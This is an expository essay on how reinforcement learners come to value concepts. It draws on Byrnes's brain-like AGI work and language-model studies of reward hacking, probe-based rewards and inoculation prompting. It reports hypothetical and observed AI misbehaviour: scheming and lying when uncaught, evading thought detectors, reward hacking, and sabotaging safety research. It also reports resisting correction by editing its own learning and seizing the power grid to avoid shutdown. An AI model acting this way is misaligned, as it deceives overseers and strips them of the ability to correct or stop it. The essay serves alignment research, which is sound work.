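Finders keepers stops other concepts from gaining value as long as the predictions are right, but it does not restore value that the first concept has lost. Suppose the intended concept, "she has what she needs", is worth 1, the thought of the reward tone is worth 0, and both are active at every handover. The robot predicts a reward of 1 and gets it, so neither value changes. Then the sensor misses a handover, and neither the reward nor the tone comes. The error is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the intended concept drops to 0.9. At the next few handovers, the reward is slightly higher than predicted, and both concepts are active, so they share the gain. After about twenty normal handovers, the intended concept has recovered only to 0.95, and the tone has risen to 0.05.

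The result is the same if the sensor sends a reward, with its tone, when the person has received nothing. Either kind of mistake moves a twentieth of the intended concept's remaining value to the tone. After 14 mistakes the intended concept has lost just over half its value, and after 45 it has about a tenth left. Normal handovers don't restore the lost value, because any two values that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly. If the sensor made one mistake in every hundred handovers, the tone would have more value than the intended concept after about 1,400 handovers.

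A concept can also lose value when the sensor works as intended but can't detect every case that matters. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a circuit that punishes an animal for seeing a big spider. Evolution could build that circuit, but not one that directly detects a spider hidden from view. At first, the thought of a hidden spider is unpleasant because it resembles the sight of one. But no punishment comes while the spider is out of sight, so a simple learner would eventually learn to tell the two apart, and closing its eyes would seem like a solution. Similarly, if the robot's sensor worked only in the kitchen, the robot could learn not to care whether the person had what she needed in the bedroom. People do worry about spiders they can't see, so the brain must have some way to prevent this loss of value.

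### The wish for reward itself

The robot's reward concept, the thought of the tone, is active at every reward, whatever the robot was doing to earn it. Random mistakes in giving reward did little harm in the diamond example, but here even random mistakes increase the value of the reward concept, because the tone sounds with every mistaken reward and is absent whenever a deserved reward is missed.

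The reward concept also gains value from new tasks. Suppose the robot learned twenty chores before it first heard the tone, and the intended concept for each, such as "the floor is clean", has a value of 1. Adding the tone to these chores changes nothing. The robot then learns twenty more chores, with the tone sounding at every reward. The intended concepts for these chores start at 0, so the tone shares the credit with them. The robot now expects too much reward from the old chores, because the tone sounds there too, and the correction lowers the value of their intended concepts as well as the tone's. If the robot keeps practising all forty chores, the tone settles at a value of about 0.49 and each intended concept at about 0.51. A plan for a new chore would then appeal to the robot partly, or even mainly, because it ended in the tone.

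Byrnes distinguishes between a weak and a strong wish for reward. A learner with a weak wish wants more reward if everything else is equal, as nearly all people want to feel good. A learner with a strong wish would do anything to get it. He considers a strong wish trivial to avoid, because the learner only needs to have given value to something else at least once, but he thinks a weak wish is much harder to avoid.

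The first claim seems too strong, since it matters how much of the other value survives. In the sensor example, 45 mistakes left the intended concept with a tenth of its value, and a robot like that would sacrifice much of what the person needed if doing so brought it a little more reward. Byrnes himself says that an AI whose values matched its reward function perfectly would want reward above all, and that an AI with a weak desire for reward might modify itself to make that desire strong.

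Byrnes thinks an AI that could give itself reward would be dangerous while it was planning to do so, even if it might later be like a person too high on a drug to do anything. It would foresee that people would shut it down and repair it, so it would have a reason to seize the power grid first, or to build a second AI to protect itself.

Byrnes thinks an AI that knows how to get reward directly might not want to try, because it would judge the plan by the values it already has. Similarly, people often avoid trying an addictive drug because they know what it would do to them. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward to match their values.

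In an exchange with a critic, Byrnes imagined an AI that gets a reward whenever a red button on the wall is pressed. The AI would probably come to value the button being pressed, and might take control of the button. But it wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and join the wires behind it, even if it knew this would produce a reward. If it did so even once, its values would change and it would want to do it again.

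The critic found this too delicate, arguing that a very simple AI would be happy to watch videos of the button, a smarter one would want the real button, and an even smarter one would want to short the wire. Byrnes replied that videos bring no reward, so the AI would soon lose interest in them, whereas an AI that never touches the wire never gets the reward that would make it want to do so. Neither had experimental evidence. Byrnes's reply also depends on the AI never shorting the wire by accident or out of curiosity.

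Byrnes's argument about candy implies that the order of learning matters, and Turner relies on this too when he wants his robot to value diamonds before it understands its training. One researcher who debated the point with him doubted that order matters much in large neural networks. The researcher thought an example pushes the network in nearly the same direction whether it comes early or late in training, whereas blocking requires early learning to shrink the effect of later examples. The researcher accepted that order might matter more in reinforcement learning than in language models. Neither side offered evidence from a system that understood its own reward.

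### Whether to keep updating

If continued learning moves value towards the reward concept, the designers could prevent this by setting the value function's learning rate to zero. The robot could still learn facts, because its world model would keep updating.

Too much updating risks what Byrnes calls over-sculpting, where the AI's desires come to fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its errors. For example, if human approval earns reward, the AI may kidnap people's families to force them to approve. Too little updating risks under-sculpting, where the AI keeps whatever values it had when the updates stopped.

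In statistics, stopping training early is a standard way to prevent a model from fitting noise. The model usually learns the true pattern before the noise because the pattern is simpler. Some alignment researchers hope that values work similarly, so that an AI would learn what its designers meant before it learned the flaws in their reward.

Byrnes doubts that the intended value would be learned first. "Don't be misleading" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the AI to keep track of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure an AI would learn the second one first, because people get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, and the AI can see this straight away. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, he makes the same argument about "coming across as honest", which he expects to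 be easier to learn than honesty. If so, freezing the AI's values early would preserve a liking for seeming honest.

One reader thought an AI would avoid getting caught only as a means to its other goals, and not because it had learned to dislike it. Byrnes replied that both can happen. A runner may avoid stubbing a toe both because it hurts and because a marathon is coming up.

The household robot could have the same problem. A smile is easy to see, so the robot may form a concept of smiles long before it has a good concept of what people need. Under finders keepers, value would then stay on the wrong concept. Byrnes bases his claim about the order on reasoning about how predictive learning works, and he reports no experiment comparing when a learner acquires the two kinds of value.

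Even if the right value came first, freezing it would create other problems. The result would depend on accidents of training, such as which situations the AI met before the updates stopped. Byrnes considers this minor compared with a problem he calls concept extrapolation. A concept like "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that change as the AI learns more and can conflict in new situations. For example, they might conflict when a helpful AI considers whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would think about the question from several angles and notice how each one felt, but an AI with frozen values would get no new guidance. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept with better ones that had no value attached, and become indifferent.

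Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is partly another word for "good". When people judge whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. The AI would have the concept but not those reactions. A reader objected that language models such as Claude already reason sensibly about unusual moral cases. Byrnes thinks they can do this mainly because they imitate human text, which he doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to do.

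Designers could pause learning only in certain situations, instead of stopping all updates or none. Byrnes proposed in 2025 that something like this helps explain human compassion, because the circuit that recognises other people learns only when a person is actually present. In 2026 he wrote that he had overstated the connection between pausing updates and kindness. He now thinks that pausing by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion.

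*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* restates the choice as the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system labels things as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest, and those labels train the AI's gut reactions. If the training continues, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, the AI's understanding will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they once did. Byrnes describes a related dilemma about particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If designers don't lock in such values, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes. If they do, they rule out moral growth and may produce an AI that breaks when the world changes.

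Byrnes says he has gone back and forth between continuing the updates and locking values in, because each option has its own problem. For now he leans towards continuing the updates, mostly because humans already live this way. He also favours an AI that studies the dangers of advanced AI and discusses the options with people, so that it starts work on the problem before some of the most disruptive changes occur. This gains some time, but he concedes that hard thinking alone could upset an AI's concepts, without any new technology. He also expects the AI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it, so whether the intended concept kept its value would depend partly on the AI's own efforts.

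### What the learner can do about its own values

A learner that understands how its values change may try to prevent the change. Byrnes imagines a man who has campaigned for several years to prevent nuclear war and is offered a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man would refuse, because the campaign would suffer if he lost his motivation. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes so as not to become addicted. A robot could also stay away from situations that might change its values, and could turn down its learning rate if it had access to its own code. This would help the designers if the robot already had the value they wanted, but otherwise it would stop them from correcting the robot.

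Byrnes considers resistance to change a very strong default but not a certainty. People often welcome changes in themselves as they get older, and he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, though he would mind very much if he stopped loving his children. Some values also give their holder little reason to preserve them. One reader gave the example of a person whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. Wearing a mask solves the problem, and disliking the smell is no reason to avoid the mask. A robot that only enjoyed the moment of helping might have no objection to losing that enjoyment, but one that cared whether people would have what they needed next year would have a reason to keep caring.

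Turner asked whether a learner could keep its values while somebody else controlled its rewards. In his thought experiment, a villain ties a person to a chair and stimulates the reward circuits in their brain, hoping to turn them into an addict. The victim vividly imagines saving a puppy's life. When the reward arrives, it reinforces the thoughts behind the imagined rescue, and the victim becomes more altruistic.

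The argument depends on credit assignment using only what is active in the brain. Turner gives the example of a blindfolded person who believes they are tasting a lollipop, while a device fakes its texture and smell and stimulates their taste buds. They might come to like lollipops more, but they wouldn't come to like having a device on their tongue, because they never thought of one.

Turner accepts that people probably can't fool their own credit assignment to this extent, and Byrnes's account of attention suggests one reason why. If a sudden punch drives out thoughts of a television show before the brain assigns credit, a powerful jolt of reward might also drive out thoughts of the puppy. Turner thinks an AI, however, might be able to write exceptions into its own learning process.

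Another researcher objected that the method requires the learner to cut its thinking off from reality whenever the reward arrives. This might work if the dangerous rewards were rare and predictable. But if everyday life kept changing the learner's values, the learner would have to do this so often that it would be useless for anything else. The method also doesn't prevent changes with other causes, such as a gradual shift in the learner's concepts or a mistake in copying its values to a successor.

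Turner does practise an everyday version. When his friend John compliments his writing, the obvious thought is that he feels good because John praised him, which could teach him to seek approval. Instead, he recalls what led to the praise. He had thought carefully that spring, noticed that a colleague's claim confused him, and stopped to ask whether it was true. He hopes this makes him value careful thinking. Since he recalls things that really happened, the objection about losing touch with reality doesn't apply. But he says he has no tight argument for the method and began using it on a hunch. The robot could do something similar by thinking back from the tone to the person's relief, if it already had some reason to prefer that thought.

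Byrnes doubts that people have any direct control over credit. In his model, the part of the brain that generates thoughts and the Thought Assessors learn from different signals and partly work against each other. He once began to cry when his boss yelled at him, although he very much wanted not to. He can bring on a few tears indirectly, by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, and he suspects that a person could come to like something they hate in a similar way, by thinking the right thoughts at the right moments. His view rests on introspection and on his model of the brain. An AI that could edit its own Thought Assessors could directly fix the value of any concept it chose, and it would choose according to whatever it valued most at the time.

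## Giving reward for the content of a thought instead of its timing

When a sensor rewards the household robot for a handover, the designers hope that the robot is thinking "she has what she needs" when the reward arrives. They could instead build a detector that reads the robot's thoughts and sends the reward whenever that thought is active. Decoded neurofeedback works like this, and so does Byrnes's idea of training a Thought Assessor on labelled videos and then rewarding whatever activates it. A perfect detector would never send the reward late or while the robot was thinking only of a smile or a tone.

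### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the learner's outward behaviour and the state of the world. The name comes from Skinner's school of psychology, which in caricature studied behaviour and ignored thoughts and feelings. Behaviorist rewards include the score in a video game and the score that a program trained on human judgements gives to a chatbot's answer. Few rewards in textbooks depend on thoughts. One that does is the curiosity reward, which a program gets for encountering something new to it.

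In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that almost any behaviorist reward will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to escape control. Designers can penalise only the lies they notice, so the rule "don't lie if you'll get caught" always fits the AI's experience, while "don't lie" fits it imperfectly.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.2 for every lie that works and −1 for every lie that the designers catch. A simple error-correcting learner with one weight for "lying" and one for "getting caught" ends up with 0.2 for lying and −1.2 for getting caught, whether the designers catch half of the lies or nine tenths of them. When the robot plans a lie that it expects nobody to notice, only the weight for lying applies, so the plan has a positive value. The two ideas always occur together only if the designers catch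 every lie, in which case each weight settles at −0.5.

Designers could set traps, in which the AI seems able to get away with breaking a rule but is penalized if it does. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doesn't expect them to change what the AI wants. Similarly, a prisoner who is punished for several escape attempts learns which escapes fail, but he still wants to get out and will leave if a riot opens the gates. The comparison is loose, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he first tried to escape, whereas an AI might want to lie only because earlier lies worked.

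Some people hope an AI would settle on "don't lie" because it is the simpler rule. Byrnes replies that programs already learn exceptions when doing so brings more reward. In Pac-Man, for example, they can learn to avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue.

One reader objected that oversight only has to be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit the overseers' mistakes, and that AI assistants could help them keep up. Byrnes accepted that this might stop the AI from going very far wrong. But his claim is about what the AI would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, and he compares the AI to a child who enjoys climbing trees and would sincerely like to go into space.

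The lying example gives both of them some support. If one lie in a hundred gets through and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight for lying first drops to −0.5. It then rises slowly and passes zero after about 25 successful lies, or 2,500 lies in all. Better oversight would delay the bad result for a long time but not prevent it.

### How another person's happiness could trigger reward

Byrnes thinks people get many rewards that aren't behaviorist. For example, someone might realise that a puzzling remark she heard an hour ago was a compliment. She feels pleased when she realises this, although nothing has just happened outside her head. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes a circuit that could produce such rewards.

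The circuit starts with inborn detectors in the brainstem that respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Any of them can switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A learned predictor, one of the Thought Assessors, then learns which concepts tend to be active when this signal comes on. After that, thinking of an absent friend can switch it on too.

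A predictor of this kind would also explain why people stay afraid of spiders they can't see. If the thought of a hidden spider brought no punishment, the fear should fade. In *Reward Function Design*, the predictor's output can set off the same reaction as the sight of a spider, so the learner generalises before the steering subsystem sends the reward. The thought then brings a real punishment each time, so the value function doesn't unlearn the fear. The predictor keeps the association because it hardly learns while a person is only imagining something.

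The circuit also needs access to the other person's feelings. Normally, the cortex's model of feelings has to match signals from one's own body. Byrnes suggests that the "thinking of a conspecific" signal turns attention away from the body for a fraction of a second, so the model settles on whatever feeling fits the rest of the thought. Since the thought is about the other person, this is the feeling she seems to have. A predictor that learned to recognise pleasure and distress from one's own feelings then responds to hers.

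He illustrates this with Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor takes its input from vision and produces stress whenever Zoe approaches, because conversations with her are usually stressful. Another takes its input from the model of feelings and learns only while a person attends to their own body. It responds when Zoe herself seems stressed.

The steering subsystem then combines the signals. It sends a reward if the person in mind counts as a friend and the predictor indicates that she is pleased. If she counts as an enemy, it sends a punishment for her pleasure and a reward for her distress, which would explain spite. The more important the encounter feels, the stronger the effect.

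The reward therefore comes while you are thinking of both the friend and her happiness, and under the recency rule the thought that she is happy gains value. But other concepts may be active too. Eye contact triggers the circuit strongly, and a friend who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. If the circuit fires mostly at such moments, the thought that gains value is "she is pleased with me". Byrnes uses this to explain why people want to be admired, and why some people's desire for admiration is much stronger than their compassion. A robot with the same circuit might come to want thanks if it got most of its rewards when people turned to thank it. Even though its designers could detect the content of its thoughts, adjacent concepts could still gain value.

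The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors and fairly confident about the echo of another person's feelings, but he calls the rest speculative and oversimplified. To support the detectors, he points out that nearly all animals have inborn behaviors towards their own species, as in mating and parenting. He also cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats they were friendly towards. As he says, neither result requires his circuit. A rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would be a behaviorist reward.

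Nobody has found the "thinking of a conspecific" signal in a brain. Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by identifying the neurons that detect faces and then examining each place they send signals to. The third version of the preprint, from May 2026, still has "a sketch" in its title.

### Finding the concept inside a machine

To build something similar, designers would need the AI to have concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward system could read. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes three ways to get them. The AI could have human-like emotions of its own, and a copy of the brain's circuit would learn from those emotions to find the concepts. It could watch humans, on YouTube for instance, until it formed concepts that helped it predict people, and programmers would then look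 inside it and label the right ones. Or the programmers could write the concepts by hand.

Byrnes suspects that writing the concepts by hand makes little sense. A list of emotions is easy to write, but the AI would still have to learn how each one relates to faces, voices and situations. He leans towards having programmers find and label the concepts that the AI has learned. Any of the three approaches would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions and moods, but no such model exists.

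The AI would also have to be thinking about a person when the circuit operates. Byrnes would use ordinary software that recognises faces and speech to direct the AI's attention to people. If the software missed some people, the AI might be indifferent to them, and if it also responded to things like teddy bears, the AI might spend its resources on their happiness.

Even a reliable detector of this kind might detect the wrong thing. The human circuit responds to feelings, so a robot with a copy of it would learn to value "she is pleased". In the glass-of-water example, that is the adjacent concept. Byrnes expects that a powerful AI with only this reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He would therefore add a reward for approval, which he thinks leads people to take pride in honesty and in respecting what others want. He has ideas for making an AI want something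 simple, concrete or tied to people's feelings, but he says he doesn't know how to make it want a complicated goal described in words. "She has what she needs" may well be closer to that kind of goal.

### Whether the learner would get round the detector

Many AI safety researchers regard this approach as dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique" because it spoils the tools people need to tell when the model is misbehaving.

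Byrnes agrees with them about language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that a brain-like AI could avoid the most direct form of the problem because it stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. The detector reads the world model, which learns by predicting what will happen next. The reward changes the value function and has no direct effect on the concepts the detector reads.

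He soon had to qualify this. Suppose the household robot can hide a broken cup in two ways. It can say there never was a cup, which sets off a deception detector, or keep changing the subject, which doesn't. Prediction learning won't create the second plan or favour it. But if the robot happens to try it and escapes the penalty, the actor will make the robot more likely to do it again. A plan that only partly avoids the detector could also bring a smaller penalty, and the robot could then improve on it step by step.

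Byrnes thinks that people also avoid triggering their own detectors. He suggests that many autistic adults find their inborn reaction to another person's anger so overwhelming that they learn, from early childhood, to direct their attention in ways that don't trigger it. They still know that the person is angry. Similarly, a robot could know that it was deceiving someone without having the kind of thought that triggers its detector.

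A reader asked Byrnes whether his earlier argument about lying applies equally to any imperfect detector of thoughts. In the numerical example, "setting off the detector" would replace "getting caught", and a deception that the detector missed would again be worth 0.2. Byrnes partly agreed, saying he thinks the argument holds for some thought-based rewards, such as curiosity, but hopes it doesn't hold for others. The best reason he has given for that hope is the separation of beliefs from desires, but this separation makes evasion develop more slowly and doesn't rule it out.

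The robot could also set off the detector on purpose. Byrnes thinks people get a faint reward just from imagining how impressed their friends would be, and wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. He considers this the source of pride, which can support good behaviour. But a robot rewarded for the thought "she has what she needs" might find it easier to imagine a contented person than to fetch a glass of water. The detector would have to distinguish what the robot believes from what it imagines.

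The designers would face the updating dilemma here too. A frozen detector becomes outdated as the robot's concepts change, while one that keeps learning can drift away from what they meant it to detect. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, adds a practical reason for freezing the detector. He thinks designers can probably build a new detector after training a model against a frozen one. If they rebuild the detector every hundred steps and keep training against it, the model may end up with thoughts that no such detector can read. He concedes that regular rebuilding would probably make the training more effective.

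### Probes as rewards for a language model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used detectors of this sort to train Google's language model Gemma 3, aiming to reduce false claims in its long answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. The reward combined other probes' scores for the retractions and corrections with ratings for readability and relevance.

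With the whole system running, the trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, the untrained model made about 31% fewer false claims.

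The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it wasn't just saying less. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,000. But the probes caught only 56% of the false claims in the final test, and the model dealt badly with 42% of the ones they caught.

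The model doesn't seem to have learned to fool the probes, partly because of how the reward was computed. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The reward therefore depended on the trained model's words, not its thoughts, which makes it a behaviorist reward in Byrnes's terms, though one computed in an unusual way. After training, Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activity, and the probes worked about as well as before. This suggests that 360 steps of training left that activity readable, though the researchers say further training might change that.

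Other work comes closer to using the learner's own thoughts. A commenter on Byrnes's post recalled an experiment in which researchers trained a hallucination probe together with a small add-on to the language model it monitored. The model became more cautious in its claims, without any other training signal. Nanda says his own group had some success suppressing unwanted concepts inside a model during training. He thinks such methods can work when the desired behaviour is easier to learn than a way to evade the detector.

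The opposing evidence comes mostly from related methods. Prasad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Luke Bailey and colleagues for the claim that a model trained against a monitor will learn to evade it. One of Nanda's critics pointed out that OpenAI had found this kind of concealment when it trained against a model's written reasoning. The critic expected developers to use probes anyway unless someone proved that probes caused the same problem.

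Nanda and another critic disagreed about which use of a probe is riskier. Nanda worries less when the probe's score reaches the model only as a reward, because the model then gets no direct information about how to change its activity to defeat the probe. The critic thought this would be worse, because the model would learn a more general way of hiding that also worked against other probes. Neither had an experiment to settle it. Nanda says it is also unknown whether a fresh probe would work on a model trained against a frozen one.

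## What language-model training shows about rewarding the thoughts behind an act

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them the only kind of AI whose thoughts before a reward people can partly read without a probe. Researchers can use them to study what happens when training rewards a good act that came from bad thoughts.

### One score for every word

A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning. A program then scores every finished answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives the formula that turns these scores into credit:

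advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers and gets two right. Every token in the right answers gets a credit of 1.73, and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when the only reward comes at the end, the step that solved the problem gets exactly the same credit as the filler around it.

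This is like an eligibility trace that never fades, with a trace decay (d) of 1. If the household robot learned this way, every thought it had had since the start of the task would get equal credit, including "she has what she needs", "she looks pleased" and the thought of the tone.

Comparing answers does some of the credit assignment that a fading trace would otherwise do. If two of eight answers are right, a phrase that appears in all eight gets two large pushes up and six smaller pushes down, which roughly cancel out. A phrase that appears in both right answers but in only two of the wrong ones gains about 2.3, whether or not it helped. GRPO therefore responds to contingency, not closeness in time. In long answers it needs many samples to do this well, because most of the credit that reaches a token reflects the effects of other tokens, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained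 Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out.

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) added fading traces to GRPO. Across five sets of maths problems, models trained this way scored over 3 points higher on average than models trained with plain GRPO. But a version that favoured both the earliest and the latest tokens also beat plain GRPO, so the result isn't evidence that the most recent thoughts deserve the most credit.

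The comparison with a brain-like learner fails because GRPO has no critic. An older method, PPO, trains one to estimate the expected reward at each token. GRPO instead uses the group's average score, which estimates only how well the model will do from the start of the problem. GRPO can't pass value back from later thoughts to earlier ones, and the reward changes the policy directly. Experiments on language models are therefore evidence about how an actor learns, not about which concepts a critic would come to value. Reward also changes the weights that store a language model's knowledge, whereas Byrnes's design keeps knowledge separate from the parts that reward trains.

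### Honest answers with dishonest reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't want. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to do this when trained only on honest answers. People often assume that a model learns to cheat because its training rewarded some cheating by mistake.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by writing an exception for the wrong one. When instructed to do this if necessary, the model cheated 28% of the time.

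The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with another language model and by hand. This left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in place during training, it cheated less.

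This was imitation, not reinforcement learning, but both raise the probability of every token in the chosen answers, which here included some suspicious reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong tests before writing a correct program for finding the smallest of three numbers.

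Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, sees it as evidence that reward reinforces the thoughts that lead to an act as well as the act. The household robot might likewise bring the water while wondering whether an empty glass would earn the same smile. Its designers would be right to reward it for bringing the water, but the reward might also make it wonder about empty glasses more often.

Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which text written by a model passes on its traits to a copy of the same model even though the text seems unrelated to them. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when the original instruction stayed in place, so subliminal learning can't be the whole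 explanation.

Several readers asked what would happen if the researchers trained a model on the answers without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the written reasoning couldn't be the cause. Azarbal agreed the test would be valuable but had not run it. The team found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

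### Asking for the cheating

Inoculation prompting aims to make a model better by adding an instruction to cheat, the reverse of the deletion that made Azarbal and colleagues' model worse. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that all cheated by working only on the test case in the problem. They added a request for this kind of program to each problem, then removed the request when they tested the model. It cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same programs without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, the model even did better than before training.

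The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But it can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Telling the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution were right made the method much less effective against flattery.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) gives a simple example. A model was trained on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the instructions during training said that the model always spoke Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

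One explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Training on a token barely changes a model that was already almost certain to write it, so the instruction leaves little for the model to learn about speaking Spanish in general. This resembles blocking, since little error is left to correct. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, the instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

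Anthropic used the method with reinforcement learning in a study published in November 2025. Its researchers let models learn to cheat on programming tasks, and the models also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an instruction during training described the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the method when training its Claude models.

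The same reward for the same act therefore had different effects depending on the instructions. In one view, rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions strengthens its tendency to act like a cheat, while rewarding it for cheating with permission strengthens a more innocent tendency. A researcher who worked on inoculation prompting suggests in an online discussion that the instruction asks for even worse behaviour than the training examples contain, so imitating the examples doesn't push the model towards a cheating character.

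*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the main result with GRPO and an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterward the model spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates and when it judged its own cheating. But after the same reinforcement learning, these models scored from 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the instruction. The documents had caused some misalignment before any reward, but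 models that learned to cheat became considerably more misaligned.

Another experiment in the paper showed that what a reward teaches can also depend on earlier training, not just on whether permission is in view when the model earns the reward. The model first read about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. After it then learned to cheat, it gave that kind of moral argument much more often, though neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny think it is easier to create a new association than to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model picks up from human writing.

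Not every replication has found a benefit from inoculation. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found none in the models it tested. Those models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways, as *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts. Golechha and colleagues agree that their results are weak evidence about inoculation, because there was so little misbehaviour to prevent. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely gets a model to correct a user's false claim, which requires the model to do more than stay quiet.

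Recontextualization, a related method, also changes the instructions after the model writes an answer and before it learns from that answer. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour. Training then pairs those answers with instructions that permit misbehaviour, so the model learns to behave well even when it doesn't have to. The perfect-labels study made the opposite switch, from an instruction that encouraged cheating to one that did not.

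### Credit to thoughts, or a change of context?

Inoculation might instead work because every training example begins with the same sentence, and the model learns to misbehave only after that sentence. Without it, the model appears well behaved because the test no longer looks like the training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven sets of experiments. In some of them, irrelevant sentences also reduced the unwanted behaviour. Rewording the inoculation instruction thousands of times, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed sentence, often brought the unwanted behaviour back. Riché and Warncke conclude that the changed context explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but they can't tell how much.

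Dubiński and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour could return under instructions that seemed harmless. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that gave it Adolf Hitler's persona, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. With the instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Tan and colleagues found it fairly easy to bring back the behaviour they had suppressed, for example by telling the model that it was evil.

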